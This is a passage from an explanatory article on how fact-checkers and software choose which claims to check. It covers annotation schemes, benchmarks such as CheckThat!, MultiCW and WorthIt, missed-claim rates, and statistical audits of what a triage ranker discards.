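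The last answer is easy in hindsight. A fact-checker in 2016 could have seen that thousands believed the story, but not that one of them would take a gun to the restaurant. If one believer is enough to satisfy the second question, many accusations against named places will pass, and most of them will never lead to an attack. Cunliffe-Jones says the model's predictions still need to be compared with real outcomes, and he calls consistency between users a challenge.

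Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studied the 2024 trial concluded that it can help focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. Their conclusion favours the process but doesn't establish its accuracy. Using the model to select claims is also difficult, because answering its first question requires some knowledge of whether the claim is false, which is what a check is supposed to find out. The model looks better suited to deciding which doubtful claims deserve a full article than to screening a day's broadcasts.

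### Turning the choice into labels

To learn which claims to check, software needs thousands of sentences that someone has marked as check-worthy or not, and those labels determine much of what it will later miss.

ClaimBuster's annotators, who were students, professors and journalists, labelled sentences from US presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy. According to Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, a sentence was check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it was true.

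The people who labelled sentences for ClaimBuster often disagreed. Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) report in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* that ClaimBuster's makers had to discard about 60% of the original sentences for lack of agreement. About 8,000 remained, of which 1,673 were check-worthy. Removing the disputed sentences made the dataset cleaner but probably also easier to classify, whereas a newsroom has to decide about disputed sentences too.

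Full Fact and its academic partners excluded importance from their labels because they considered it subjective, liable to change with the news and best left to fact-checkers. Annotators only labelled what kind of claim, if any, a sentence made, using seven categories.

| Category | Example | Share of sentences | Counts as a claim in the final scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity in the past or present | "Free schools are outperforming state schools" | 9.9% | Yes |
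| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility" | 2.6% | Yes |
| Current laws or rules of operation | A rule on how many children one adult may look after | 1.9% | Yes |
| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% | No |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax" | about 23% | No |
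| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% | No |

Eighty volunteers, recruited through Full Fact's newsletter, labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television. The aim was five labels per sentence, and volunteers could see the two sentences before the one they were labelling. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues measured agreement across the seven categories with Krippendorff's alpha and got 0.46, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

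The researchers then reduced the categories to two, claim and non-claim, and tested two definitions of a claim. When they counted only quantities as claims and set aside predictions and personal experience, alpha rose to 0.70. When they counted the four categories in the table, it was 0.53. They chose the second definition despite the lower agreement, because fact-checkers cared more about missing few claims than about consistent labels. A narrow definition can raise agreement, but it lowers recall.

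Among the seven categories, the most common disagreement was between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", with 668 cases, about five times as many as any other pair. The volunteers could recognise a statistic, but they disagreed about what counts as a claim. Both categories count as non-claims in the final scheme, so merging the seven categories into two removed this disagreement. A majority vote then decided the labels, and 1,527 of the 6,304 sentences were excluded because too few people had labelled them or there was no majority.

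Agreement falls further when annotators must also judge whether a claim is worth checking. *MM-Claims* (2022) covers social media posts that combine text and images. In its training data, alpha was 0.53 when annotators only had to decide whether a post contained a verifiable claim, and 0.39 when they also had to decide whether the claim was check-worthy. In the test data the figures were 0.57 and 0.47. When three annotators chose three different labels, the researchers recorded the post as a claim that is not check-worthy, because two of the three had seen a claim and only one thought it worth checking. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but it means that software is trained to leave out posts that one annotator wanted checked.

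Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which more annotators would correct. Some comes from missing context. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024), which compares the guidelines of five datasets, estimates that about 10% of the test claims in one dataset make sense only with the surrounding sentences, as with "That's also false." Some comes from differences in what people value. One of the five sets of guidelines excludes jokes, trivial claims and uninteresting ones, so each annotator must decide what is uninteresting. An annotator following those guidelines could fairly discard the Tyson picture as a joke, although the Ukrainian editor had a good reason to keep it.

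Annotators' academic training may also affect how much they agree about check-worthiness. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues cite a Norwegian master's thesis in which annotators with a background in the natural sciences agreed with one another, while those from the humanities and medicine agreed less. The thesis kept only 264 of its 2,100 labelled sentences as high quality, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

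### How little outlets overlap

Researchers can build a dataset without guidelines by recording what fact-checkers chose to check. Gencheva and colleagues did this for the four televised debates of the 2016 US election, three presidential and one vice-presidential. They used the published analyses of nine outlets, including CNN, NPR, PolitiFact and *The New York Times*, to record which of the 5,415 sentences each outlet had annotated for factuality.

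| Outlets that selected the sentence | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| At least one | 880 |
| At least two | 388 |
| At least three | 197 |
| At least five | 57 |
| All nine | 1 |

Of the 880 selected sentences, 492 were each chosen by only one outlet. If all 880 deserved a check, NPR, which selected the most, would have a recall of 42%, and *The Washington Post*, which selected the fewest, would have 11%. All the outlets were professional newsrooms working on the same few hours of speech.

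The overlap is still far greater than chance. If each outlet had picked as many sentences as it did, but at random, three or more outlets would have agreed on only about 15 sentences, compared with the actual 197. Part of the difference comes from outlets agreeing that greetings and questions are not claims. Even so, there seem to be a few claims that most fact-checkers would want to see, and many others where the choice depends on the outlet.

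The figures also make the outlets look more divided than they were. Gencheva and colleagues explain that each outlet followed its own editorial line and did not try to be exhaustive. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues point out that a journalist who annotates a transcript will not mark the same claim every time a candidate repeats it. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) gives an example from a 2016 presidential debate, in which Donald Trump's sentence "I did not support the war in Iraq" has the label "not check-worthy" and "I was against the war in Iraq", seven lines later, has the label "check-worthy". The paper attributes such pairs to the subjectivity of the task, but the journalist may have commented once and moved on. Software trained on these labels would learn a distinction that no fact-checker intended.

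The overlap can be even smaller outside the debates, when outlets choose from everything a politician says. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only one statement in ten. The sample contained 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 *Post* articles about the 2016 presidential candidates, according to *Matching claims appendix for "'Fact checking' fact checkers"* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* puts the number of shared statements at 77, which is 24% of the *Post*'s checks but under 7% of PolitiFact's. The two outlets gave these statements the same rating 49 times and a close one 22 times, so they agreed far more on verdicts than on what to check.

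A later comparison seems to contradict this. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the *Post* had also covered 77.4% of the false and misleading statements by President Trump that PolitiFact checked, compared with 7% in Lim's sample. The likely explanation is that the *Post* tried to log every false or misleading claim Trump made during his presidency, and a list that long will include most of what anyone else picks. Low overlap between outlets therefore reflects small budgets as well as different judgement, and the Gencheva figures don't distinguish between the two.

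An outlet's failure to check a claim is weak evidence that the claim did not deserve a check. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* reports a test of this in which two annotators relabelled samples from three datasets, defining a check-worthy claim as a checkable assertion about the world. They largely agreed with the existing labels for Wikipedia and Twitter. In political speeches, where the labels came from news outlets and fact-checking organisations, both annotators found many more check-worthy sentences than the dataset recorded. Their definition was broader than a newsroom's, so not all of the extra sentences were oversights.

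### Whether selection can be objective

Critics of fact-checking have taken this sort of inconsistency as a sign of a deeper problem. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained only one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events. They argued that these habits assume facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for real political debate about them. They also criticised how fact-checkers select statements.

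The way an outlet chooses claims can distort comparisons between politicians. Suppose it checks 50 statements by each of two politicians and finds 30 false for one and 15 for the other. Even if all 100 verdicts are correct, they don't establish that the first politician is wrong twice as often, as readers may conclude. The outlet chose the statements, and it may only have been better at spotting the first politician's doubtful ones.

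Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had made the same selection error they criticized, because they drew on several outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She also took the agreement between fact-checkers as evidence that their checks are accurate. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that political biases could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

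Uscinski is right that agreement between fact-checkers could reflect shared bias as well as shared accuracy. But his side can't infer bias from low overlap alone either, since two unbiased outlets with small budgets would also pick different claims. Better evidence could settle disputes over verdicts, but it may not settle disputes over selection, because people who know the same facts can still disagree about which harms matter most. Allein and Moens (2020) reach a similar position in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* after studying how organisations choose claims. They define check-worthiness as varying with time, place and context, and they doubt that such a subjective concept is a suitable filter for detecting claims.

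An organisation can apply the same procedure to everyone. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues report that Full Fact, to remain impartial, could not use the speaker's identity when selecting claims to check. They therefore left out speaker information when they rebuilt Gencheva and colleagues' system for comparison, although the original used it. Leaving out the speaker's identity protects against one obvious bias, but others can remain. For example, one party may talk more about subjects with good statistics and so make more of the claims that software recognises.

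Even when the labels leave out importance, a person or a tool still has to judge it. In Full Fact's television sample, 804 of the 4,777 sentences with a majority label (17%) were claims. At that rate, a third of a million sentences a day would yield about 56,000 claims to choose among.

### Full Fact's tools

By 2025 Full Fact was using software to make part of that choice. Its monitoring tools collect material from newspapers, television, radio, online videos, social media and the official record of the British parliament. One model, trained on 10,000 articles labelled by topic, assigns each article to one or more of 17 topics, such as health or education. Other models identify who is making each claim and what type of claim it is.

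The claim-type model removes the most sentences. According to Full Fact, it reduces hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands, so very roughly nine in ten are gone before anyone looks at a ranking. The removed sentences include predictions, which the 2018 scheme still counted as claims. Most of them are no loss, but a sentence can belong to two types. Full Fact's example of a prediction cited the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, as saying that school funding would fall by 5%. A fact-checker could not verify the fall in advance but could check whether the institute had predicted it. A filter that removes predictions might still discard the sentence.

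The software then scores each claim by how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time, and each morning it displays the highest-scoring claims under topic headings. Each topic has its own places on the page, so a busy day in politics can't push out all the health claims, as it might in a single list. But the highest-scoring claim in a quiet topic may be shown instead of a more harmful one in a crowded topic. Fact-checkers can find the missing claim by searching the whole collection by keyword, speaker or source, but only if they already suspect it is there.

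Liu and colleagues cite an earlier report in which fact-checkers complained about the ranking in a tool that Meta, the owner of Facebook, provided to its partners. The ranking combined users' reports with measures of popularity, but fact-checkers found it hard to trust because nobody outside Meta could see how it did so.

In early 2025 Full Fact described a newer, experimental system that uses generative AI to find health claims in videos. It searches a transcript for passages that make specific claims, give specific advice or use emotive language, and ranks them. Fact-checkers watch those parts of the video before deciding whether to check anything. In a popular two-hour podcast, the tool located the section with serious vaccine misinformation.

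These cues are about as close as the published description comes to an estimate of harm. Advice matters because listeners may act on it, and several fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed associated emotive language with claims that spread. But the cues are in the wording, while much of the harm depends on who is listening. Calm, technical advice to stop taking a medicine could be more dangerous than an angry complaint about hospital parking. Full Fact has separately worked on a framework for large-scale "information incidents", which Sehat and colleagues summarise under scale, demographics, novelty, polarisation and gravity. People apply this framework to a whole situation, such as an election or an epidemic, rather than to single sentences.

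Full Fact does not ask models whether a claim is true, because the answer depends on knowledge of the world and on reasoning. In 2025 it wrote that no model could reliably answer that question. It does find generative models good at identifying who makes a claim in an article and whether two claims mean the same thing, which they can work out from the text alone. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so reliability may be a weaker objection now. But even with a much better model, ranking claims by how likely they are to be false would still differ from ranking them by check-worthiness.

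Check-worthiness also depends on things outside the text, as the Pizzagate and Tyson examples show. Full Fact accepts a rough estimate of it because a person reviews the result, but that person can correct only the claims the tool ranks too high.

Full Fact's accounts of its tools include volumes, numbers of users and successful finds, but not how often the tools miss claims worth checking. In one case, the software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and got a newspaper to issue a correction too. The 25 Arabic-speaking organisations that received the tools have published over 200 checks of claims found with them. These cases show that the tools find claims worth checking, but a tool that missed most such claims could produce the same results.

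A small comparison from 2018 comes closest to measuring how often a claim detector misses claims in daily use. Full Fact's live tool showed fact-checkers a transcript with the detected claims in bold and let them highlight any sentence they found interesting. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues found that, in four live sessions, the model had detected every claim that people highlighted. In laboratory tests on labelled sentences, the same model had a recall of only 0.80, meaning it missed a fifth of the claims.

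Several things could explain the perfect score. Fact-checkers highlight the claims that matter to them, and those may be easier to detect than the average claim. The score also comes from only four sessions, and the published account doesn't give the number of highlighted claims. The most serious problem is that fact-checkers could see the bold type while they were choosing claims. One said of reviewing a programme afterwards, "I no longer have to read the whole transcript, just the highlighted bits." Someone who reads this way will rarely highlight a sentence that isn't bold, so a claim missed by both the model and the reader would not count against the model.

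The comparison also tested only whether the tool could detect claims, not whether it could rank them. Ranking is harder, and it now decides what appears on the morning list. It is unclear whether any other fact-checking organisation has measured a miss rate in daily use. Full Fact could have done so in 2018, when it still assigned people to watch the entire programme or read the entire transcript so that nothing would be missed. If some of them had worked from a transcript without bold type, their choices would have provided an independent count of the claims the model missed.

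## Benchmark tests: how many check-worthy claims machines miss

Benchmarks avoid the weakness of Full Fact's live sessions because people label the sentences before any software marks them. The software then scores the sentences without access to the labels, and researchers count the check-worthy ones it missed. However, researchers often publish only a combined score, which is not enough to work out the missed-claim rate.

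### How a ranker learns to score claims

ClaimBuster uses a hand-picked set of features that might matter, including a sentence's words, their parts of speech, its length, its emotional tone and the kinds of names in it. A classifier learned from the labelled debate sentences how much weight to give each feature. A number in a sentence, for example, suggests that it contains something a fact-checker could look up. ClaimBuster uses the weights to score new sentences and ranks them by score.

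Since about 2020, most systems have started from a language model such as BERT, which has already been trained on a large amount of text. Researchers then train the model further on labelled claims, a step known as fine-tuning, and no longer have to choose features themselves. The model gives each sentence a probability of being check-worthy, and sentences can be ranked by that probability.

In a newer method, prompting, researchers give a large language model instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and ask whether a claim is check-worthy. This needs little or no labelled data, but the model usually answers with a word rather than a score. In *WorthIt*, Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli tested prompted and fine-tuned models on Italian social media posts and could compute ranking measures only for the fine-tuned ones. Researchers can also ask a prompted model for its confidence. *Claim Check-Worthiness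 Detection* found that these confidence scores can rank claims reliably if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the claims scored at 0.7 are check-worthy.

### Scores on a short list

The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it ignores the order of the claims the tool flags. Average precision accounts for order by measuring, at each check-worthy claim in the ranked list, the share of claims up to and including that one that are check-worthy, and then averaging those shares. Precision at k is simply the share of the top k claims that are check-worthy.

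Suppose five of ten claims deserve a check. Tools A and B flag the same six claims, those five and an advertising slogan, but Tool A ranks the slogan first and Tool B ranks it sixth. A fact-checker with time for only the top two claims would check one that deserves it using Tool A and two using Tool B.

| Measure | Tool A (slogan first) | Tool B (slogan sixth) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
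| Average precision | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Missed-claim rate if someone reads all six flagged claims | 0% | 0% |
| Missed-claim rate if someone reads the top two | 80% | 60% |

Both tools have the same F1, although one gives the fact-checker twice as many useful claims. Tool B ranks the claims perfectly, but three of the five good ones still go unread because the fact-checker has time for only two. The missed-claim rate implied by benchmark recall normally assumes that someone has time to read everything the tool flags.

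### The CheckThat! competitions

Much of the research on check-worthiness has used data from CheckThat!, a yearly competition in which organisers publish labelled examples and teams submit predictions for a test set. Check-worthiness was the only task to appear in all seven editions from 2018 to 2024. The first edition used political debates in English and Arabic. The competition added tweets in 2020, covered six languages in 2022, and added posts with images in 2023. The early editions treated the task as ranking, but by 2022 the main measure was F1 on a yes-or-no decision. The 2025 and 2026 editions dropped check-worthiness for other parts of fact-checking, such as verifying numerical claims.

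*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the last edition of the lab to include this task. It gives F1 but not recall. Because precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which puts an upper limit on the share of check-worthy claims missed.

| Language | Test items | Share check-worthy | Best F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Missed-claim rate the best F1 allows |
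|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 341 | 26% | 0.802 | 0.41 | 0–33% |
| Dutch | 1,000 | 40% | 0.732 | 0.57 | 0–42% |
| Arabic | 610 | 36% | 0.569 | 0.53 | 0–60% |

The range is wide even for English, so an F1 of 0.8 is a weak measure of how many claims a system misses. The Arabic result is poor. A program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.53 and beaten five of the 13 teams.

The team that won the English test fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model's results varied from run to run, so the team took a majority vote over five runs. The runner-up scored 0.796. Only 88 sentences in the test were check-worthy, so the runner-up would have matched the winner by getting about one more of them right.

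### Missed-claim rates in recent tests

Four more recent tests give more detail on misses. The largest, *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026), has 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy. WorthIt has 2,160 Italian posts about migration, climate change and public health from 2017 to 2022, and 34% of them are check-worthy. *HINTSOFTRUTH* (van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues) pairs about 27,000 English claims with images, some of them machine-made. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) labels 1,615 English claims from hateful and non-hateful messages on a white supremacist forum, and tests only prompted models.

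The table shows the highest-scoring model of each kind.

| Test | Model | Method | F1 | Missed-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCW | mDeBERTa | Fine-tuned | about 0.92 | about 8% |
| MultiCW | Nemotron-4 340B | Prompted | about 0.79 | about 21% |
| WorthIt | BERT-it xxl | Fine-tuned | 0.75 | 20% |
| WorthIt | LLaMAntino-3 | Prompted | 0.68 | 22% |
| HintsOfTruth (real pairs) | TinyBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 10–12% |
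| HintsOfTruth (real pairs) | Pixtral | Prompted | 0.91 | 5–8% |
| Hate-speech study | OLMo2-32B | Prompted | not reported | 38% in hateful messages, 30% in others |

These rates are not fully comparable. Hyben and colleagues report recall averaged over check-worthy and other texts, so the MultiCW figures are exact only if a model errs at the same rate on both. The HintsOfTruth ranges cover two collections of image-and-claim pairs taken from published fact-checks. In the hate-speech study, a miss is a claim that the first human annotator called check-worthy and the model did not.

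A model can also miss few claims by flagging most posts. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 missed only 1% of the check-worthy posts on WorthIt, far fewer than BERT-it xxl. But its precision was 38%, which means it flagged about 90% of all posts, while BERT-it xxl flagged about 39%. A fact-checker using Llama 3.1 would have almost as much to read as one with no tool.

In the same benchmark, how many check-worthy posts a person misses depends heavily on how many they have time to read. Daffara and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data at a time, or 432 posts, of which about 148 were check-worthy. Across the fine-tuned models, an average of 90–95% of the top 25 posts were check-worthy, as were 80–85% of the top 100. Someone who read only the top 25 would miss about 84% of the check-worthy posts, compared with 83% under a perfect ranking. Someone who read the top 100 would miss about 44%, compared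 with 32% under a perfect ranking. A better model could reduce the misses by about 12 percentage points for someone reading 100 posts, but it would hardly help someone reading 25, because nearly all of those misses come from reading so few.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Fine-tuned models did better on MultiCW and WorthIt, and a prompted model did better on HintsOfTruth. The difference may depend largely on how closely the training data resembled the test data.

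Van der Meer and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on tweets from CheckThat! 2023 about COVID-19, technology and climate change. On test tweets from the same collection, the best was BLIP, which processes both text and images, with an F1 of 0.79. Pixtral, a larger model that was prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.59. On HintsOfTruth, whose claims come from other sources, Pixtral scored 0.91 and BLIP 0.66. A team that chose its ranker by the CheckThat! scores would have picked BLIP, which missed 23% of the check-worthy text-image pairs in HintsOfTruth from Indian, Kenyan and South Sudanese news and 46% of those from social media.

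Pixtral also succeeded partly because the test is easy. Most of the pairs that are not check-worthy are photo captions, such as one about a man in a black hat taking a picture. A capable model can tell such captions from rumours with little need to judge importance. In practice, a ranker has to separate important claims from unimportant ones that look similar. Pixtral also needs at least a hundred times as much computation as the fine-tuned models, which is a drawback for software that must score everything. TinyBERT, which has about a thousandth of Pixtral's parameters, came second.

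The prompt also affects how well prompted models perform. On MultiCW, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 59% to 75% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 73% to 65%. Ocampo and colleagues found that adding one example of each class to the prompt raised OLMo2-32B's missed-claim rate in hateful messages from 38% to 57%. A team that edits a ranker's prompt should therefore measure its missed-claim rate again.

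Prompted models in the WorthIt test often confused whether a claim is verifiable with whether it matters. Daffara and colleagues first asked each model whether a post made a verifiable claim and then whether it was check-worthy. Depending on the model, 13–30% of posts were classed as check-worthy but not verifiable, a combination the guidelines rule out. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT-it xxl to recognise verifiable claims as well as check-worthy ones, its missed-claim rate fell from 24% to 20%.

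All the prompted models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. Leading models are now much stronger, so fine-tuned models may no longer outperform prompted ones on MultiCW. The missed-claim rates are better evidence of how misses vary within a test than of how many claims the best current ranker would miss.

### Where the misses fall

The tests suggest that missed claims often concern the same subject or the same people, which would make an average missed-claim rate of 10% less reassuring.

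On MultiCW, mDeBERTa's average error rate was 3% on formal text and 12% on informal text such as social media posts. According to Hyben and colleagues, the misses tended to be informal claims with implicit or sarcastic wording. The gap may be partly an artefact of the dataset. The formal check-worthy texts came from fact-checking articles and related datasets, while many of the formal texts that were not check-worthy came from Wikipedia, so a model could separate the two fairly well by recognising an encyclopaedia's style.

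Accuracy also varied by language. Fine-tuned models classified 96–98% of the Portuguese, French and German texts correctly, but only 80–81% of the Arabic ones. On four languages absent from the fine-tuning data (Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch), mDeBERTa's error rate rose from 8% to 12%. XLM-R's rose from 8% to 17%, and to 25% on informal text. The mix of topics was similar to that of the main test, so the new languages are the more likely cause of the increases.

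The effect of new topics is harder to isolate. In CheckThat! 2024, the Arabic test tweets were about the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, while the training data came from earlier editions. This may help explain the low Arabic scores, but the MultiCW results suggest that Arabic is difficult for these models anyway. BLIP's failures on HintsOfTruth are similarly ambiguous, because the source and style of the claims changed along with the topics. Whatever the cause, a newsroom's ranker is likely to be weakest when a new crisis produces claims unlike those in its training data.

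With instructions alone, ten of the 12 models in the hate-speech study missed a larger share of the check-worthy claims in hateful messages than in other messages from the same forum. Llama-70B missed 67% in hateful messages and 46% in the others, and Qwen2.5-72B missed 71% and 56%. Mixtral-8x7B missed a slightly smaller share in hateful messages, 30% compared with 34%. Check-worthy claims made up about half of all claims in hateful messages and about a third elsewhere. The people those messages attack would bear much of the harm from the missed claims. The result comes from a single forum, and human annotators disagreed fairly often about these claims, which limits how well any model could match them.

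### Claims that need context

Some claims are hard to recognise because the sentence alone gives too little information. *RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on the related but easier question of whether a text makes a verifiable claim at all. The model missed 19% of the verifiable claims in tweets about COVID-19 and 50% of those in single sentences from political speeches and debates. It never wrongly labelled a political sentence as a verifiable claim, so it was answering "no" in unclear cases.

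Many of the misses were broad statements without names or dates. One speaker said of neglected roads and bridges that "we found a way to make significant progress". A fact-checker could look up what the state had built, but the model treated the sentence as rhetoric. About 30% of the verifiable political sentences contained no recognisable name or event, compared with 5% of the verifiable tweets. Sarcasm caused some of the misses on tweets. One user joked that for years nobody had asked about KFC's secret herbs and spices but everyone wanted to know what was in the vaccine, and the model did not detect the checkable part.

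Li and Zubiaga gave the model web search results, with scores for how relevant and credible they were. This lowered the missed-claim rate only from 50% to 47% on the political sentences, which contained little to search for.

Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *ContextClaim*, tried short summaries of Wikipedia articles about the people, places and organisations in each text. They counted missed claims and false alarms on 251 tweets, 149 of which made verifiable claims.

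| Model | Verifiable claims missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, tweet only | 23 of 149 (15%) | 71 of 102 |
| Llama 3, with summary | 7 of 149 (5%) | 86 of 102 |
| RoBERTa, tweet only | 13 of 149 (9%) | 63 of 102 |
| RoBERTa, with summary | 18 of 149 (12%) | 48 of 102 |

The summaries removed two thirds of Llama 3's misses, but with them it flagged 228 of the 251 tweets, so most of the gain came from flagging more tweets. For example, an accurate summary about Alaska led it to classify "Alaska made history this year" as verifiable. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model, rejected more tweets when given the summaries and so missed a few more claims. Across both models with summaries, the remaining misses included quotations and anecdotes that contained a checkable fact, metaphors that obscured one, and claims for which the system had found no article or an irrelevant one.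 There were only 25 such misses, too few to reliably estimate how common each type is.

Missing context may also explain less of the trouble with political sentences than the GPT-4o result suggests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on other sentences from the same political collection and tested it without added context. It reached an F1 of 0.89, so it missed at most 19% of claims, compared with GPT-4o's 50%, even though the sentences were just as short and vague. GPT-4o's threshold for a verifiable claim seems to have been too high, and labelled examples from the same kind of text can correct that.

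### What the labels leave out

Hyben and colleagues made MultiCW half check-worthy texts to compare models under controlled conditions, but a newsroom receives a different mix. Suppose a ranker classifies 92% of both classes correctly, roughly as mDeBERTa did, and 1,000 of a day's 100,000 sentences deserve a check. The ranker finds 920 of them and wrongly flags 7,920 others, so its precision falls from 92% on the benchmark to about 10%. If staff can read 1,000 sentences and take the flagged ones in no particular order, they will see about 104 that deserve a check. The missed-claim rate is then about 90%, although the ranker's recall is still 92%. A good ranking would lower the missed-claim rate, but MultiCW's published scores do not measure ranking.

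A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable on a benchmark can also overwhelm a newsroom. Van der Meer and colleagues accepted a 30% false-alarm rate from their fine-tuned models on CheckThat! data because they cared more about recall than precision. Full Fact processes about a third of a million sentences a day, so the same rate there would produce close to 100,000 false alarms daily.

The labels have gaps of their own, because annotators tend to mark only the clearest cases. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, tried to correct for this by treating every unmarked sentence as undecided. They first trained a model to estimate f, the probability that annotators would mark a given sentence. Its average over sentences that annotators did mark, c, estimates how often a deserving sentence gets a mark. The probability that an unmarked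 sentence deserves one is then

(1 − c) ÷ c × f ÷ (1 − f)

If c is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the result is 0.25 × 1.5, or about 38%. Wright and Augenstein used these probabilities to estimate the true share of check-worthy sentences. They then relabelled the most likely unmarked sentences as check-worthy until the share in the data matched the estimate, and trained a new model.

The correction improved results on Twitter rumours and on Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. On Wikipedia, the missed-claim rate fell from 16% to 14%, which is less than the variation between training runs. On political speeches, models did better without any correction. Wright and Augenstein attribute this to the labels, which are much more subjective than in the other two collections. Their method assumes that the marked sentences are a random sample of those that deserve a mark. That is doubtful for news outlets,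 which choose what to mark according to their own editorial lines.

Benchmarks can even give opposite labels to similar sentences. Wright and Augenstein counted a Wikipedia sentence as check-worthy if it had a citation, since an editor had thought it needed support. Hyben and colleagues counted the Wikipedia sentences they collected as not check-worthy, reasoning that Wikipedia is common knowledge. A ranker trained on one collection would do badly on the other, and its score on either would be a poor measure of how well it finds the sentences a fact-checker would want to see.

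The labels are human judgements, so a missed-claim rate leaves out any claim that deserved a check but that the labellers passed over. The check-worthy pairs in HintsOfTruth all come from published fact-checks, so a claim that no outlet ever investigated can't count as a miss. In WorthIt, a post counts as check-worthy only if both annotators thought it was, which was true of 739 posts. Another 317 posts, which only one annotator thought were check-worthy, count as not check-worthy. If all 1,056 deserved a check, a model that matched the labels perfectly would miss 30% of them, but its measured missed-claim rate would be 0%.

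## Audits and field trials that count what triage missed

A benchmark has a label for every sentence, but a review team has labels only for the items it reviewed, which the ranker chose. In the earlier example, a team with flawless reviewers would calculate the ranker's recall as 80 out of 80, or 100%, if it used only the labelled outputs. The true recall was 80%, because 20 more bad outputs were among the 99,000 that nobody read.

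Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Suppose a test comes back positive for 80 of 100 people who have a disease. Doctors biopsy everyone with a positive result but only one in ten of those with a negative result. They confirm the 80 and find about two of the other 20, so the test seems to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. Here, it counts each case found among the negatives as ten, which returns the estimate to 80 of 100. The correction depends on how the doctors chose whom to biopsy. If they picked the negatives who looked ill, they can't assume that each case they found represents ten. If they biopsied no negatives, they can't use the correction to estimate how many cases the test missed.

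Computer scientists call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. In the usual example, a judge releases some defendants on bail and jails others, and only the released ones can fail to return to court. A model trained on the released defendants may do badly on the jailed ones, since the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that the file does not record. A ranker trained on reviewers' verdicts has the same problem, and it can keep missing the same kind of fault. If it ranks an unfamiliar fault low, nobody opens those items, and the next round of training data contains no examples of the fault.

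A team can get the missing labels by reading a random sample of the discarded items, planting known problems, or waiting to see which cleared items cause trouble.

### Random audits when failures are rare

In a random audit, the team samples items the ranker rejected and mixes them into the ordinary queue so that reviewers don't know which items it rejected. The team then counts the bad items in the sample. If it sampled one rejected item in 100, each bad item found represents about 100 bad items among all those rejected.

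Often the audit finds no bad items in its sample, but some may remain among the other discarded items. If a share q of the discarded items is bad, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. That chance falls to 5% when q × n is about 3, so a clean sample of n items rules out, with 95% confidence, any share of bad items above roughly 3 ÷ n. With a clean sample of 300 items, the limit is 1%, or 990 of 99,000 discarded items.

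| Items audited, none bad | Misses still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean sample if there are really 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 297 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 59 | 35% |
| 14,850 | 20 | 4% |

A ranker can have low recall even if a sample of 300 outputs that triage skipped contains no bad ones. If the ranker found 80 bad outputs and might have missed 990, its recall could be as low as 7%.

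To show that triage missed at most 20, the team would need a clean sample of about 14,850, nearly 15 times the review budget. (An exact calculation gives roughly 13,200, because a sample this large covers a noticeable part of the pile.) If there really are 20 misses, the audit would probably fail, because a sample of that size contains three of them on average and comes up clean only 4% of the time. If the audit finds three, the team has to allow for about 50 misses. The team could expect to prove "at most 20" only if the true number were much lower, perhaps two or three.

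Auditors also miss bad items. If they miss a quarter of the ones they read, as reviewers did in the example, the limit after a clean sample of 300 rises from 990 to 1,320.

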